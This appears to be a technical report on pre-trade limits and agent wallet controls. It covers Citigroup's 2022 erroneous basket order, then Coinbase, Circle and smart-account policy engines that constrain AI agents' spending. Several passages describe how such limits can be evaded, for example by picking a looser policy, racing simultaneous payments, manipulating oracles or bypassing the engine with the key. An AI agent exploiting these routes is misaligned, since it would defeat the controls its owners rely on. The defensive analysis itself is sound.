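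The $2 billion limit on a single stock had the right coverage but was far too high. The average order in the intended basket would have been worth about $166,000. The trader's mistake multiplied each order by about 7,700, so the limit could catch a stock only if the trader had meant to sell more than about $260,000 of it. Three days after the incident, the firm cut the limit to $250 million, which would have caught every stock with an intended sale above about $33,000. But 291 orders just under the new limit could still add up to almost $73 billion, so a lower limit on each stock does not replace a limit on the total.

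A third limit was too loose. CitiSmart suspended sales of a stock when its price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent because the pandemic had made prices volatile. That was defensible, but nobody reviewed the change for the next two years. On 2 May 2022 the control paused only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. The firm restored the 5 per cent threshold within days, and the PRA later concluded that it would have significantly reduced the sales. An automatic expiry date on the temporary change would have forced someone to reconsider it.

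Other incidents in the PRA's notice raise doubts about how strictly the firm enforced its hard limits. On a system that gave clients prices for derivatives, traders made about 985 changes to a maximum-value limit between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that company policy required. Of these, 31 raised the limit. The traders did not know they needed approval. ESMA's briefing does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader can change its settings or avoid it by splitting the order.

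In January 2021 the firm switched off a check that it believed another system duplicated. A software bug also switched off several other checks, including one against repeated orders. In May 2021 the firm's router sent more than a million orders for one stock to an exchange, at about 600 a second. The exchange noticed first, and the firm's own monitoring did not detect the orders because its alerts came from the check that was no longer running. A monitor that depends on a block for its information offers little protection when that block fails.

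Hard blocks can also do harm when they stop only part of a transaction. In May 2018 a client wanted to move a holding to Citigroup, which required the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange refused both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and got the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction, but they did not see the alert about the rejected sale until the auction had closed. Without the offsetting sale, the purchase moved the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. For linked orders, an all-or-nothing check is safer than a separate check on each part.

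Eleven days after the 2022 crash, the firm added a $4 billion hard block on baskets to the London system. The block would stop a repeat of that order, but its limit is about 69 times the amount the trader meant to sell. A tenfold typing error would produce a $580 million basket, which would pass. A much lower hard block would catch that error but would also refuse large orders that clients wanted. The $100 million soft block is better suited to catching such an error, provided that the block displays the total and someone reads it.

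### The fines and later guidance

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. The fines totalled about $78 million, well above the trading loss.

Both regulators criticised the missing hard blocks, the badly set limits, the pop-up and the monitoring. The FCA concentrated on the order, and based its fine on the desks' revenue since May 2013, when New York introduced the limit that London lacked. The PRA penalised failings from April 2018 to May 2022 and put more weight on the firm's slow response to repeated warnings from its supervisors and auditors. It also faulted the firm for testing each system separately. Nobody had tested what the later systems would do if a trader wrongly overrode a soft block, as happened with this order.

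Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, also fined Citigroup's German affiliate €12.975 million for inadequate limits and for failing to prevent erroneous orders (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Zawya connected the fine to the 2022 sales. Nasdaq Stockholm's disciplinary committee fined the affiliate a further 6 million Swedish kronor.

In its briefing, ESMA now asks firms to apply size limits to the original order as well as to the smaller orders an algorithm splits it into, and to check the running total of those smaller orders. Firms should also record how often their limits trigger and review the settings periodically. When AI generates the signals that other software turns into orders, the firm should account for that when setting its limits. The briefing explains binding rules but is not itself binding.

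Reviews of other firms have found similar weaknesses in oversight of the controls. The Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025) found that most firms had the required controls, but at one of them risk managers took no part in governing or monitoring them. In the UK, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined firms that trade with their own money. All of them had pre-trade controls, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*, but some had not clearly established or documented who was responsible for them.

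## Coinbase and Circle: limits enforced by the company that runs the wallet

Knight and Citigroup applied limits to their own trading. Someone who connects an AI agent to a personal account usually has no such systems and relies on the company that runs the account to reject bad orders. Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, and Circle, which issues the dollar-pegged digital currency USDC, both offer limits that do this. The limits run on the company's servers, so they still apply when the model fails to follow its instructions, but the customer has to trust the company.

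### Trading limits at Coinbase

On 11 June 2026, Coinbase launched Coinbase for Agents, a service that gives outside AI assistants access to customer accounts. Assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT could trade cryptocurrencies and derivatives from the start, according to *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026). Coinbase later added US stocks. A customer could ask for a single recommendation, or give the agent an investment thesis and let it trade.

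At launch, Coinbase promised that customers would "soon" be able to set a maximum trade size. Until then, the main safeguard was a separate portfolio that the customer could fund with a small sum and make the only one the agent could access. This puts a firm cap on losses, because the agent can spend only what the portfolio holds. But Coinbase offers these separate portfolios only for direct purchases and sales of cryptocurrency. US futures trade only in the customer's default portfolio, so a customer who wants the agent to trade them must give it access to that portfolio.

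The order limits became available on 11 November. A customer can cap the value of each order and the total value of all orders in any 24 hours. Neither a prompt nor the agent can change these caps, but if the customer sets none, the agent can place orders of any size.

Reports differ on what else came with the update. Bulusu (2026), in *Coinbase rolls out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*, wrote that customers could choose product permissions. A week after the update, EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Fees and Order Controls for ChatGPT Trading Plugin* (2026) reported that these permissions, including an option to disable derivatives, were still to come. Coinbase's documentation covers permissions for actions and portfolios, such as letting an agent read balances but not place orders. EconoTimes also described a loss threshold that stops the agent's trading until the customer restarts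 it. Coinbase's overview of its limits does not list this threshold, so customers should check their settings before relying on it.

Coinbase refuses an order if a limit applies and it cannot work out the order's value, whereas Citigroup's system let the trader continue when a price was missing. The limits never block a cancellation and do not apply to closing a position, so an agent that has used up its allowance can still reduce its risk. An order can still exceed a cap, because Coinbase values it when the agent submits it and a market order can cost more by the time it executes. When buying, the agent can avoid this by specifying the amount to spend.

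### Approval of each order

On 17 November Coinbase released an official ChatGPT plugin that adds an approval step. Coinbase shows a confirmation card before the plugin places, changes or cancels an order, or converts between dollars and USDC. The spending limits still apply even if a customer approves a card carelessly.

Customers can instead set up a custom connection, which has no Coinbase card. In its guide, Coinbase tells the agent to trade only when the user requests or approves it, but that is a prompt instruction, and the outcome depends on the assistant. In Coinbase's tests of this kind of connection, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation in the chat, while ChatGPT created the order in one turn. Claude's desktop app refused most orders that its web version created.

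Approval can catch mistakes that a spending cap misses. Coinbase warns that weaker models may trade the wrong product, for example by buying ether with dollars instead of USDC. The order's value is the same either way, so only someone who reads the order would notice.

Approving every purchase through the plugin takes the customer's attention. One of Coinbase's launch examples is an agent that buys $20 of ether every day for two weeks, which would require 14 approvals. With the custom connection, the agent could make these purchases without any approvals, and a $20 cap on each order would still limit the damage from a mistake. The 24-hour cap would need to be higher than $20, because a purchase made a few minutes earlier in the day than the previous one would fall within the same 24 hours and exceed a $20 cap.

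OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, also requires a person to approve every purchase. Wagman (2026) argues in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that this safeguard will not last and should not, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only "a faster checkout button". The objection is fair for frequent small payments. For a rare, large order, a short pause does little harm, and a person who sees few requests is more likely to read them.

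### Circle's caps and address rules

Circle's agent wallets are designed more for payments and blockchain transactions than for exchange trading. A customer who sets a transfer limit must choose four caps: per transaction, daily, weekly and monthly. Circle rejects requests that exceed any of them. If the customer sets no transfer limit, Circle applies a default limit of 100 USDC a month. This is safer than Coinbase's approach because the default covers customers who forget to set a limit.

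The caps count USDC and EURC, Circle's euro equivalent, but not the other tokens a wallet can hold. A customer can set one limit for all the supported Ethereum-type blockchains and another for a single blockchain. Where both apply, the stricter value is used for each cap, whereas *AESP* uses the more generous policy.

Address rules let a customer allow or block particular recipients and contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that an agent might use to exchange or lend tokens. Each list applies to one blockchain, so an agent that works on three blockchains needs three lists. Circle recommends an allowlist of contracts alongside the transfer limit, because a limit on amounts does not restrict which programs the agent uses.

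### One refused order

Suppose a Coinbase customer caps an agent's spending at $500 per order and $2,000 per 24 hours. The agent has placed orders worth $1,700 in the past 24 hours and now tries to buy $400 of ether.

1. The model writes a tool call that specifies the asset, the amount and the portfolio.
2. The assistant's software sends the call to Coinbase through the connection that the customer authorised.
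3. Coinbase confirms that the agent may place orders in that portfolio.
4. Coinbase compares the order with both caps. The $400 is within the $500 cap, but it would bring the 24-hour total to $2,100.
5. Coinbase refuses the order, and the error message tells the agent that $300 of the limit remains.

The refused order does not reach the market, regardless of how the model responds to the message. The agent can report the refusal, wait until earlier orders are more than 24 hours old, or propose a purchase of up to $300, which the customer's limits already permit.

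Refusals at Circle also happen on the company's side. Circle's *Transaction states and errors* describes a general sequence in which the platform can deny a transaction after its initial checks and before sending anything to the blockchain. If refusals under a spending policy follow this sequence, they don't appear on the blockchain, and the owner depends on Circle for any record of what the agent tried to do.

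### The trusted set

The model is not in the trusted set for these limits, and neither are the web pages and documents that might mislead it. The agent also never sees the keys to a Circle wallet. The limits do depend on the following:

- **The provider's code**, which must check every request and add up the amounts correctly. Coinbase's code also needs accurate prices to value orders.
- **The provider's staff**, or at least those who can alter the code or a customer's settings.
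- **The login system**, which must distinguish the customer from everyone else. Circle sends a one-time code by e-mail, and each login lasts 28 days.
- **Whoever may change the limit.** This is meant to be the customer, but Circle warns that anyone who can read the customer's inbox can log in and change the spending policies. The e-mail account and its provider are therefore also in the trusted set.

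Customers cannot inspect the code that makes the decision. For example, according to Circle's documentation, the caps count token approvals, which let another address withdraw tokens from the wallet later. But a copy of Circle's instructions for AI agents, skills.sh's *agent-wallet-policy* (2026), tells agents to call this coverage unverified unless they can confirm that Circle has deployed it. The documentation is good evidence of how the limits are meant to work, but weaker evidence of what the servers do on a given day.

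Circle reduces how much customers must trust it by splitting the signing key into two parts, both of which are needed to sign a transaction. Circle says it cannot move funds without the user's involvement, but it hosts the computers that hold the parts. The split restricts Circle's power to spend a customer's money, but the customer still relies on Circle to refuse an agent's over-limit request.

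### Why changing a limit needs stronger authority

Both companies let an agent read its limits but not change them, in line with Anderson's requirement that an enforcing mechanism be tamper-proof.

A mistaken limit change can also lead to a much larger loss than a mistaken payment. If a wallet holds 10,000 USDC and has a cap of 50 USDC per transaction, a mistaken payment loses at most 50 USDC, while a mistaken change to the cap could expose all 10,000. Payments may happen hundreds of times a day, so having a human check each one would defeat the purpose of the agent. Limit changes are rare enough to check slowly and carefully.

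Circle provides a single command-line tool for both setting policies and making payments, so it needs a clear barrier between the two. It requires a second e-mailed code for every change to a limit, and skills.sh specifies that a person must enter the code in their own terminal. This stops an agent that can only use the wallet from changing its limits. However, the code goes to the same inbox as the login code, so it adds little protection if someone else can read that inbox. Confirmation on a separate device would be a more independent check.

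Reducing a limit should be easier than raising it, since a mistaken reduction usually only delays a payment. At Coinbase, setting a limit to zero pauses all the agent's orders. Circle asks for a code to raise or lower a limit, and a customer must reset an existing limit before setting a new one. Until the new limit is set, the wallet falls back to 100 USDC a month if no other custom limit applies. Address lists have no such fallback, so Circle advises customers to restore them before the agent resumes spending.

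Papper's *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* describes a planned feature of the agent wallets from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. When an agent reaches its cap, an authorised person will be able to raise the limit or approve a one-time addition of funds. The one-time addition is safer for an unusual expense because it leaves the ordinary limit in place. If the limit is raised instead, someone has to remember to restore it, which Citigroup failed to do with its price threshold.

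### When permitted payments add up

A cap on each payment does not limit total spending. Coinbase lets agents buy market data through x402, a protocol for attaching small payments to web requests, and caps each payment at 5 USDC. At that price, 200 purchases would cost 1,000 USDC without breaching the cap. A customer can tell the agent to spend no more than 1 USDC on research, but Coinbase warns that its servers do not enforce such a budget, though it says other account controls may apply.

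Cloudflare's design does include a cap on total spending. The company announced its wallets in summer 2026, before payments were available, with three controls: an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. Fortune (2026) described these controls as optional. An agent with a $10 allowance could try many services that cost a few cents each, and its owner would lose at most $10.

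An agent can stay within a spending total and still make payments its owner would not want. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* argues that the three controls amount to a budget rather than a policy, because they cannot express how one payment should relate to another. A company might want to forbid an agent from paying two vendors for the same thing within an hour, or to require approval for the first purchase from any merchant. A policy engine that kept a history of payments could enforce both rules, since each violation happens at a specific step. The rule about new merchants is easy to program, but the rule about duplicate purchases is harder because the engine would need to recognise that two vendors were selling the same thing.

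InfoQ also raises the question of simultaneous payments. If an agent starts five $3 payments at once, the engine might check each against a $10 allowance before subtracting any of them, and $15 would leave the wallet. An engine can prevent this by reserving the money as soon as it approves a payment. Cloudflare had not published how its allowance would handle this.

Other failures depend on what the owner wanted. Wagman imagines an agent with $5,000 to arrange a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. No spending cap could have caught the flights, but a rule requiring approval for non-refundable bookings would have.

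A daily cap on how much an agent trades does not limit its total losses. An agent that trades $2,000 a day and loses 1 per cent of that amount each day would lose $600 in 30 days without having an order refused. The loss threshold that EconoTimes described would address this more directly, although assets the agent had already bought could keep losing value after it stopped trading. Trades that are each permitted can also together amount to market manipulation.

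### What the provider offers in return

A company that runs the policy engine can improve it quickly. Coinbase went from no order limits to two in five months, and a correction on its servers protects every customer at once. The company can also weaken a check just as quickly, perhaps without customers noticing.

Providers also have information that a single customer lacks. Coinbase applies its existing transaction monitoring to agents' payments, and Circle screens transfers against sanctions lists before submitting them to the blockchain. A provider can notice when several customers start paying the same suspicious address. It can also keep each customer's rules private, whereas anyone may be able to read the rules in a public blockchain contract.

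Recovery is a more limited advantage of company-run wallets. A Coinbase customer can revoke an agent's access in the account settings and ask support for help with a locked account. Customers have to use the right control, though, because clearing the chat does not disconnect a Coinbase agent, and logging out of Circle's tool deletes the credentials on the user's computer without ending the session at Circle. Coinbase also warns that x402 payments cannot be reversed once they settle.

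The customer carries much of the remaining risk. Coinbase's disclaimer makes users solely responsible for reviewing and authorising what their agents do. It does not specify who would bear the loss if Coinbase's own limit failed. The US Market Access Rule, by contrast, legally requires brokers to maintain their checks on share orders.

Someone who already keeps money at Coinbase needs little extra trust to rely on its limits, because the company could lose or freeze the money anyway. A customer may choose Circle's wallet because Circle cannot spend the money on its own, but that customer still depends on Circle's servers to block an agent's mistakes. Removing that dependence would require a limit in the code of the blockchain account itself.

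## Smart accounts: limits enforced by a contract

On a blockchain such as Ethereum, a program called a smart contract controls a smart account. The contract can give an AI agent a key with fewer rights than the owner's and reject any request that exceeds those rights. The computers that maintain the blockchain all run this check, so no single company can skip it, whereas Coinbase or Circle could skip a check on its own servers.

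### How the contract checks a request

The agent signs its requests with a *session key*, a restricted key that the owner can cancel. LambdaClass' *Ethereum Agent*, an introduction to a software library for agents' wallets, gives the example of a key that can sign transactions of up to 0.1 ether for one hour, only to specified contracts and only a set number of times. A thief who stole that key could use it only within those limits.

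Many of these accounts follow ERC-4337, an Ethereum standard that Algithami found was becoming the default for agents' wallets. A payment goes through the following steps:

1. The agent's software writes a request that specifies the asset, amount, recipient and function to call, and signs it with the session key.
2. A service called a bundler submits the request to the blockchain. The bundler can delay or ignore a request, but changing it would invalidate the signature.
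3. A shared contract, the EntryPoint, passes the request to the smart account.
4. The account works out which key signed the request and looks up that key's scope, including its expiry date.
5. The account reads its spending counter and tests the asset, recipient, function and amount against the owner's rules.
6. If every test passes, the account updates the counter and makes the payment. Otherwise the transaction reverts, which means that the blockchain undoes all its effects and the money stays where it was.

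The account checks which function the agent calls because the agent could otherwise easily get around the allowlist. Most tokens have a "transfer" function, which sends money, and an "approve" function, which lets another address withdraw money later. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, treats these approvals as a separate way to delegate spending. If the agent could approve a stranger, the stranger could later withdraw money directly through the token's contract, bypassing the account's checks.

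A contract with a daily cap of 5,000 USDC and an allowlist might work like this:

```
function execute(request, signature):
    key = signer_of(request, signature)
    require key is active and has not expired
    require request.nonce has not been used
    require request.asset == USDC
    require request.function == "transfer"
    require request.recipient is in allowlist

    if today() != last_day:
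        spent = 0
        last_day = today()
    require spent + request.amount <= 5000

    mark request.nonce as used
    spent = spent + request.amount
    transfer USDC to request.recipient
```

The nonce is a number that the account accepts only once, so nobody can submit the same signed payment again. The contract raises the counter before it sends the money because some transfers trigger code in another contract, which could call the account again before the first payment finishes. If the transfer fails, the blockchain undoes the change to the counter.

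The program's counter resets at midnight, so an agent could spend 5,000 USDC at 23:59 and another 5,000 two minutes later. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period, like Coinbase's, would prevent that, but the contract would have to store and read more of its payment history, and every stored item adds a fee.

ERC-4337 also separates validation from execution. Algithami points out that the standard restricts which data a contract can read during validation, and that conditions may change before execution begins. A safe account therefore has to check anything that can change, such as the spending total, when it executes the payment.

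### What ERC-8196 specifies

Ethereum developers publish shared interfaces as numbered documents called ERCs. Cronian and Johnson (2026), in *ERC-8196*, define a wallet that executes an agent's transaction only under a policy that the owner has registered on the blockchain. Each policy contains the following:

| Subject | Policy fields |
|---|---|
| Parties | The owner's address, the agent's address and the agent's identity number |
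| Actions | A list of permitted actions, such as "transfer" or "swap" |
| Contracts | A list of permitted contracts and a list of blocked ones |
| Amounts | A maximum per transaction and, optionally, per day |
| Time | A start and an expiry |
| Risk | The highest risk score at which the agent may act |

The agent must sign every action separately. The signature covers the target contract, the amount, the data, a nonce and the *policy hash*, a short fingerprint of the policy. It proves only that someone with the agent's key requested this action under this policy, although the standard calls it a proof that the action complies. So the contract still has to check the action against the rules.

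The amount limits are in wei, the smallest unit of ether, so they may not restrict payments in other tokens, such as USDC. When an agent sends USDC, the transaction's ether value is zero, and the amount and recipient are in the data sent to the USDC contract. A wallet that compared only the ether value with the cap would therefore allow a USDC payment of any size. The list of permitted contracts would not help, because it must include the USDC contract for any USDC payment to work, and the policy has no field for permitted recipients. To stop a $20,000 USDC transfer to an unapproved address, a wallet would need to decode the data and apply rules that go beyond the standard's fields.

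The signature also includes a commitment to a random number, which is meant to stop whoever hosts the agent from rerunning the model until it produces a convenient answer. But the interface has no function for revealing the number later, so each developer has to decide how to check it, and according to the standard, manipulation by the host remains a risk.

Each entry in the audit trail contains a hash of the previous one, so if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next. To save on fees, wallets may store the entries off the blockchain and periodically publish a fingerprint of them on it. Whoever stores the log could still rewrite entries added since the last fingerprint and recalculate their hashes. Refused requests are harder to trace than completed payments because a revert erases any event the contract recorded while handling the request.

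### From a published standard to a working wallet

ERC-8196 dates from March 2026 and already has Final status, which means its text is settled but doesn't mean anyone has shown a wallet built on it to be safe. Several of its protections are optional or only recommended, including the daily limit and the "active containment" that would respond to violations in real time.

There is little evidence from deployed wallets. In the *ERC-8196* thread on Ethereum Magicians, a developers' forum, a developer named Richard reported deploying an implementation on the Base blockchain. It runs nine checks in a fixed order and passes its 19 tests. It identifies the action from the data that the wallet will execute, so an agent cannot sign a "transfer" and then execute a different action. Richard found no public reference implementation or shared tests, and offered to write a test suite. Cronian replied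 that a reference implementation existed and would be added to the standard's files.

Richard's contracts show that a developer can deploy the design on a live blockchain, but not how the design performs against attackers or with an agent that manages substantial sums. That evidence has to come from other live systems, such as the DX Terminal Pro vault.

The thread also showed that developers could easily misread the policy's "minVerificationScore" field. It sets a maximum, despite its name, because lower scores mean lower risk. With the field set to 20, a correct wallet accepts an agent that scores 5 and rejects one that scores 90. A wallet that treated the field as a minimum would do the opposite.

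*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) specifies that outside companies produce the scores by checking an agent's token, media content, contract code, web application and wallet. An update in its forum thread described the overall score as a simple average of the checks that apply. If each check runs from 0 to 100, an agent that scores 100, the worst result, on its contract code and 0 on the other four checks would average 20 and pass. ERC-8196 makes an exception for the wallet check, where signs of malicious activity must lead to rejection whatever the average.

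The same update made it optional for providers to publish scores on the blockchain, yet ERC-8196 requires the wallet to look up a score before every action. Richard could not find an open source of scores and used a mock source. Cronian pointed to a website that supplies scores, but a contract cannot query a website, so someone would have to run an oracle that copies the scores onto the blockchain.

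Developers may also disagree about what counts as compliance. An older version of the text from Ethereum Improvement Proposals requires wallets to check that the agent is listed in a separate identity registry. The current version drops that requirement, and Cronian confirmed that the wallet does not have to do the check itself.

### Control levels, from an open key to shared approval

A contract is only one layer of a possible defence. Algithami's *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* sets out four levels of control:

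| Level | How the agent gets a transaction signed | Expected risk if something is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | It holds an unrestricted key | Catastrophic loss |
| L1 | It signs under a smart account's spending limits and lists of permitted contracts and functions | Loss within those limits |
| L2 | It also needs approval from an off-chain policy engine, after a mandatory simulation | Low if one component fails |
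| L3 | Secure hardware or several holders of key parts must also sign, and high-value actions need several approvers | Very low unless several layers fail |

A simulation runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state to show its effects before anyone signs. It can expose a hidden transfer or a bad exchange rate, although prices may move before the real transaction executes.

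The risk descriptions are Algithami's judgements, not measured loss rates, and they depend on each level keeping the controls of the levels below it. If an off-chain engine sits in front of an unrestricted key and fails, nothing limits the loss. The higher levels also conflict with the need for speed. Algithami's sample configuration for a cautious agent requires simulation and human approval above $5,000. The one for an active trader aims for a response within 100 milliseconds. It splits the signing key, as the top level (L3) requires, but turns off mandatory simulation, which belongs to the level below.

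### Intents and decision records

At L2, the signing service needs proof that the policy engine approved each transaction it signs. Algithami proposes two documents for this purpose. Both are designs for a future standard, and the survey does not test them in a live system.

The agent first writes a *transaction intent*, which specifies the desired outcome and acceptable conditions. For a token swap, the intent would give the asset and amount to sell, the minimum amount to receive, and a deadline. Intents leave out the technical route, which other software can work out.

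The policy engine then checks the intent and issues a *policy decision record*. The record contains a hash of the intent, the decision, the policy version, an expiry time and the name of the signing service that may rely on it. The engine can approve an intent with tighter conditions, such as a lower maximum value. Before signing, the service verifies the engine's signature and the hash, checks that it is the named service and that the record has not expired, and applies any tighter conditions. An agent cannot substitute a different intent after approval, because the hashes would differ.

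Two gaps remain. The hash covers only the intended outcome, so the signing service must separately confirm that the final transaction would produce it. The detailed format also requires a deadline but makes the nonce optional. Without a nonce, an agent could present the same approved intent twice before the record expired, unless the signing service kept a list of used intents.

A matching hash also doesn't show that the intent is correct. In one of Algithami's examples, the description for human readers gives the deposit as 1,000 USDC, but the machine-readable amount is 100,000,000 units, which is 100 USDC because the currency has six decimal places. A decision record would bind both numbers despite the mismatch. The description should therefore come from software that reads the actual amount, not from the agent.

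Decision records could make refusals easier to investigate. Their format can include a rejection and the reason for it, so an owner could keep signed evidence of what the agent attempted even when nothing reached the blockchain.

### AESP's eight checks

*AESP* shows what an off-chain policy engine might check. Suppose an owner uses the sample policy from its planned evaluation. An agent that has 300 USDC and has already spent 450 USDC that day asks to pay a supplier 80 USDC at 14:00.

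| Check | Policy | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount | At most 100 | 80 | Pass |
| 2. Time | 09:00 to 21:00 | 14:00 | Pass |
| 3. Recipient | Ten listed addresses | Listed | Pass |
| 4. Blockchain | Three listed | Listed | Pass |
| 5. Method | Four listed | Listed | Pass |
| 6. First payment | A person reviews it | The agent has paid under this policy before | Pass |
| 7. Remaining balance | At least 10 | 220 | Pass |
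| 8. Budget | 500 a day, 2,000 a week, 5,000 a month | 530 for the day | Fail |

The last check tests the budget and reserves the money in one step, which avoids the problem with simultaneous payments that InfoQ raised about Cloudflare's wallets. AESP keeps a separate budget for each asset and does not convert between assets, so it needs no price oracle. But an owner who allows 500 a day in each of two dollar-pegged currencies has allowed $1,000 a day in total.

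The sixth check tests only whether the agent has made any successful payment under the policy, not whether it has paid this recipient before. After the first review, a policy without an allowlist would therefore let the agent pay a new recipient with no further review.

A request that fails goes to the owner for approval and expires after 30 minutes by default. According to the paper, an attacker could wear the owner down with, say, 50 requests in half an hour, and AESP does not yet limit how many an agent can send. The owner can also freeze the agent, which stops all new signatures.

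AESP's engine is ordinary software outside the blockchain. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee is void if the agent can bypass the engine and call the signing functions directly. It recommends running the engine and the signing code in an isolated process that stores the budgets and policies where the agent cannot change them. This process reads the amount and recipient from the transaction itself rather than from the agent's description.

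LambdaClass' library also keeps its limits off-chain, in a small "constraints engine" that LambdaClass describes as the only code that must be correct. LambdaClass says an agent cannot get around the limits by importing a different module, but that holds only if the agent cannot read the private key. With the key, it could sign through any other software. A smart account would still apply its limits to transactions signed with a stolen session key.

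AESP has 208 software tests but no published results from its evaluation. The planned evaluation uses 1,000 unauthorised requests and 500 legitimate ones. The target is to block at least 90 per cent of the unauthorised requests and to stop or escalate at most 5 per cent of the legitimate ones. About 50 of the unauthorised requests would pass every check individually, such as those in a rapid series that uses up the daily allowance within minutes.

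### Why the most permissive policy decides

AESP approves a request if any one of the agent's policies accepts it. Suppose that an owner creates two policies, with no first-payment review in either:

- **Supplies:** up to 100 USDC per payment and 500 a day, to three suppliers, between 09:00 and 21:00.
- **Urgent repairs:** up to 2,000 USDC per payment and 5,000 a day, to anyone, at any time.

| First request of the day | Supplies | Urgent repairs | Outcome |
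|---|---|---|---|
| 80 USDC to a listed supplier at noon | Pass | Pass | Approved |
| 1,500 USDC to a stranger at 03:00 | Fail | Pass | Approved |
| 3,000 USDC to a listed supplier at noon | Fail | Fail | Sent to the owner |

The repairs policy accepts everything that the supplies policy accepts, so the supplies policy no longer restricts the agent. The rules don't check whether the stranger is a plumber or whether the repair is urgent. AESP also counts spending per agent, not per policy. After the 1,500 USDC payment, the agent's total exceeds the supplies policy's daily limit, so later payments that day can be approved only under the repairs policy.

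The owner could fix this by listing two repair firms in the second policy. The payment to the stranger would then fail under both policies. The policies would not combine to allow more than each does alone, because a request has to pass all eight checks of a single policy. So an agent could pay 1,500 USDC to a repair firm, but not to a supplier.

ERC-8196 has a similar problem. The agent's signature specifies which policy applies, so an agent with two valid policies can choose the looser one. Registered policies cannot change, so an owner who wants a lower limit has to register a new policy. If the owner forgets to revoke the old one, the agent can keep using the higher limit until the old policy expires.

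### What still has to be trusted

When a contract enforces a limit, that limit no longer depends on trusting the agent, its model or its host, though it still depends on trusting several other people and programs.

Anyone can inspect a smart account's published code, but the code can still contain mistakes that defeat the account's limits. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes an audit in which the security firm Quantstamp found two serious flaws of this kind in a smart account with session keys. In one, the spending check wrongly assumed that the account's state would not change across several calls, so a key with a spending limit could drain the account. In the other, a storage error gave every session key the same permissions.

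**Upgrade and administrator keys.** Many contracts are *proxies*, which keep a fixed address but forward each request to a second contract containing the rules. Whoever holds the upgrade key can replace that second contract and remove a limit. The *ERC-8192* thread, about a proposed standard for managing a vault's assets under a mandate, warns that checking a proxy's code fingerprint does not generally guarantee that the code behind it stays the same. A user could see the same address and fingerprint after the rules had changed. Removing the upgrade key would end this risk, but then nobody could repair flaws like those Quantstamp found. A compulsory delay before upgrades is a reasonable compromise if someone watches for pending upgrades and the owner can withdraw before they take effect.

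The owner's key is just as powerful if it can register policies. A participant in the ERC-8196 thread noted that binding an action to a policy is secure only if nobody else can create a malicious policy. ERC-8196 records an owner for each policy but does not specify who may call the function that registers it.

**Oracles.** A cap of 5,000 USDC needs no price, but a $5,000 cap on a volatile token does. If an attacker can make a $10 token appear to cost $5, the contract will let the agent send 1,000 tokens, worth $10,000. The ERC-8192 thread warns that someone with borrowed money can briefly manipulate a current-price feed, and suggests using an average over time instead. An average is harder to manipulate but slower to reflect real price changes. Automated systems can also produce wrong values without an attacker, as losses at the lending protocol Aave have shown.

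**The owner's choice of limits.** The same payment control gives very different protection depending on the limits the owner sets. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment controls for agents, uses five policy levels. The loosest permits payments of up to $50,000 to anyone, so if an attacker persuades the agent to send $40,000, the payment is within the policy and the control approves it. The third level permits at most $500 per payment, to one recipient, with a daily cap.

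### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Some rules need private information or more computation than a contract can do cheaply. An owner can move those checks off the blockchain without giving the agent an unrestricted key, but each method adds something else the owner must trust. Kim (2026) notes in *ERC-8199*, a draft standard for agents' wallets, that session keys, secure hardware and shared keys all involve some trust and trade-offs.

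Secure hardware holds the key in a protected part of a processor or in a dedicated device. Software inside it checks the amount, recipient and deadline, and signs only if they satisfy the policy. The agent's host cannot read the key, and the policy can stay private. But the owner relies on the hardware's manufacturer, the software inside it and anyone who can update that software. If the account on the blockchain has no rules of its own, it will accept any valid signature, including one from compromised hardware.

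Another option is to split the key among the agent, the owner's device and a policy service, which takes part in signing only when a transaction meets the rules. The service can block a transaction only if every signature requires its part. Algithami describes the arrangement as a cryptographic veto, but if any two of the three parts are enough, an attacker who controls the agent and the owner's device can sign without the service. Requiring the service's part for every signature prevents this, but an outage at the service then also stops legitimate payments.

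A *zero-knowledge proof* proves that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private inputs. An agent's software could prove that a payment satisfies a hidden policy, and the contract would check the proof instead of the rules themselves. A supplier list could then stay confidential, and a complicated rule might cost less to check on the blockchain, though producing the proof takes extra computation.

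This approach requires less trust in the machine that applies the rule, because a false result should fail verification. But it requires trust in the proof system, the contract that verifies the proofs, and the programmers who translate the policy into a form the system can prove. The private data must also be accurate, just as an oracle's prices must be.

Participants in the ERC-8196 thread proposed zero-knowledge checks because rules on the blockchain are public and can be costly. One participant noted that such checks would need a different interface and therefore a separate standard. Cronian kept ordinary signatures as the basis of ERC-8196 but said research on zero-knowledge checks would continue. Gong considers the technique too specialised for now to replace an institution's own governance.

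### Simple rules on the blockchain, judgement elsewhere

Putting every risk rule in a contract has drawbacks. A fixed rule still applies in a genuine emergency, each extra check costs money, and publicly visible rules may reveal a firm's suppliers or let an attacker learn the largest payment that will pass. Gong therefore proposes enforcing spending caps, approved assets and recipients, time windows and key revocation as close to the wallet as possible. Questions that require interpretation, such as whether an approved supplier is appropriate for a particular purchase, can stay off-chain, with a record of each decision and a person to handle doubtful cases.

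Routine off-chain rules can be stricter than the contract's limits and easier to change. A firm with $100,000 in a smart account might set a contract cap of $5,000 a day. Its off-chain policy engine could allow up to $1,000 a day and require a manager's approval for anything above that. The manager could approve a $4,000 purchase without changing the contract, and the firm would not have to publish its reasons for approving or refusing a payment.

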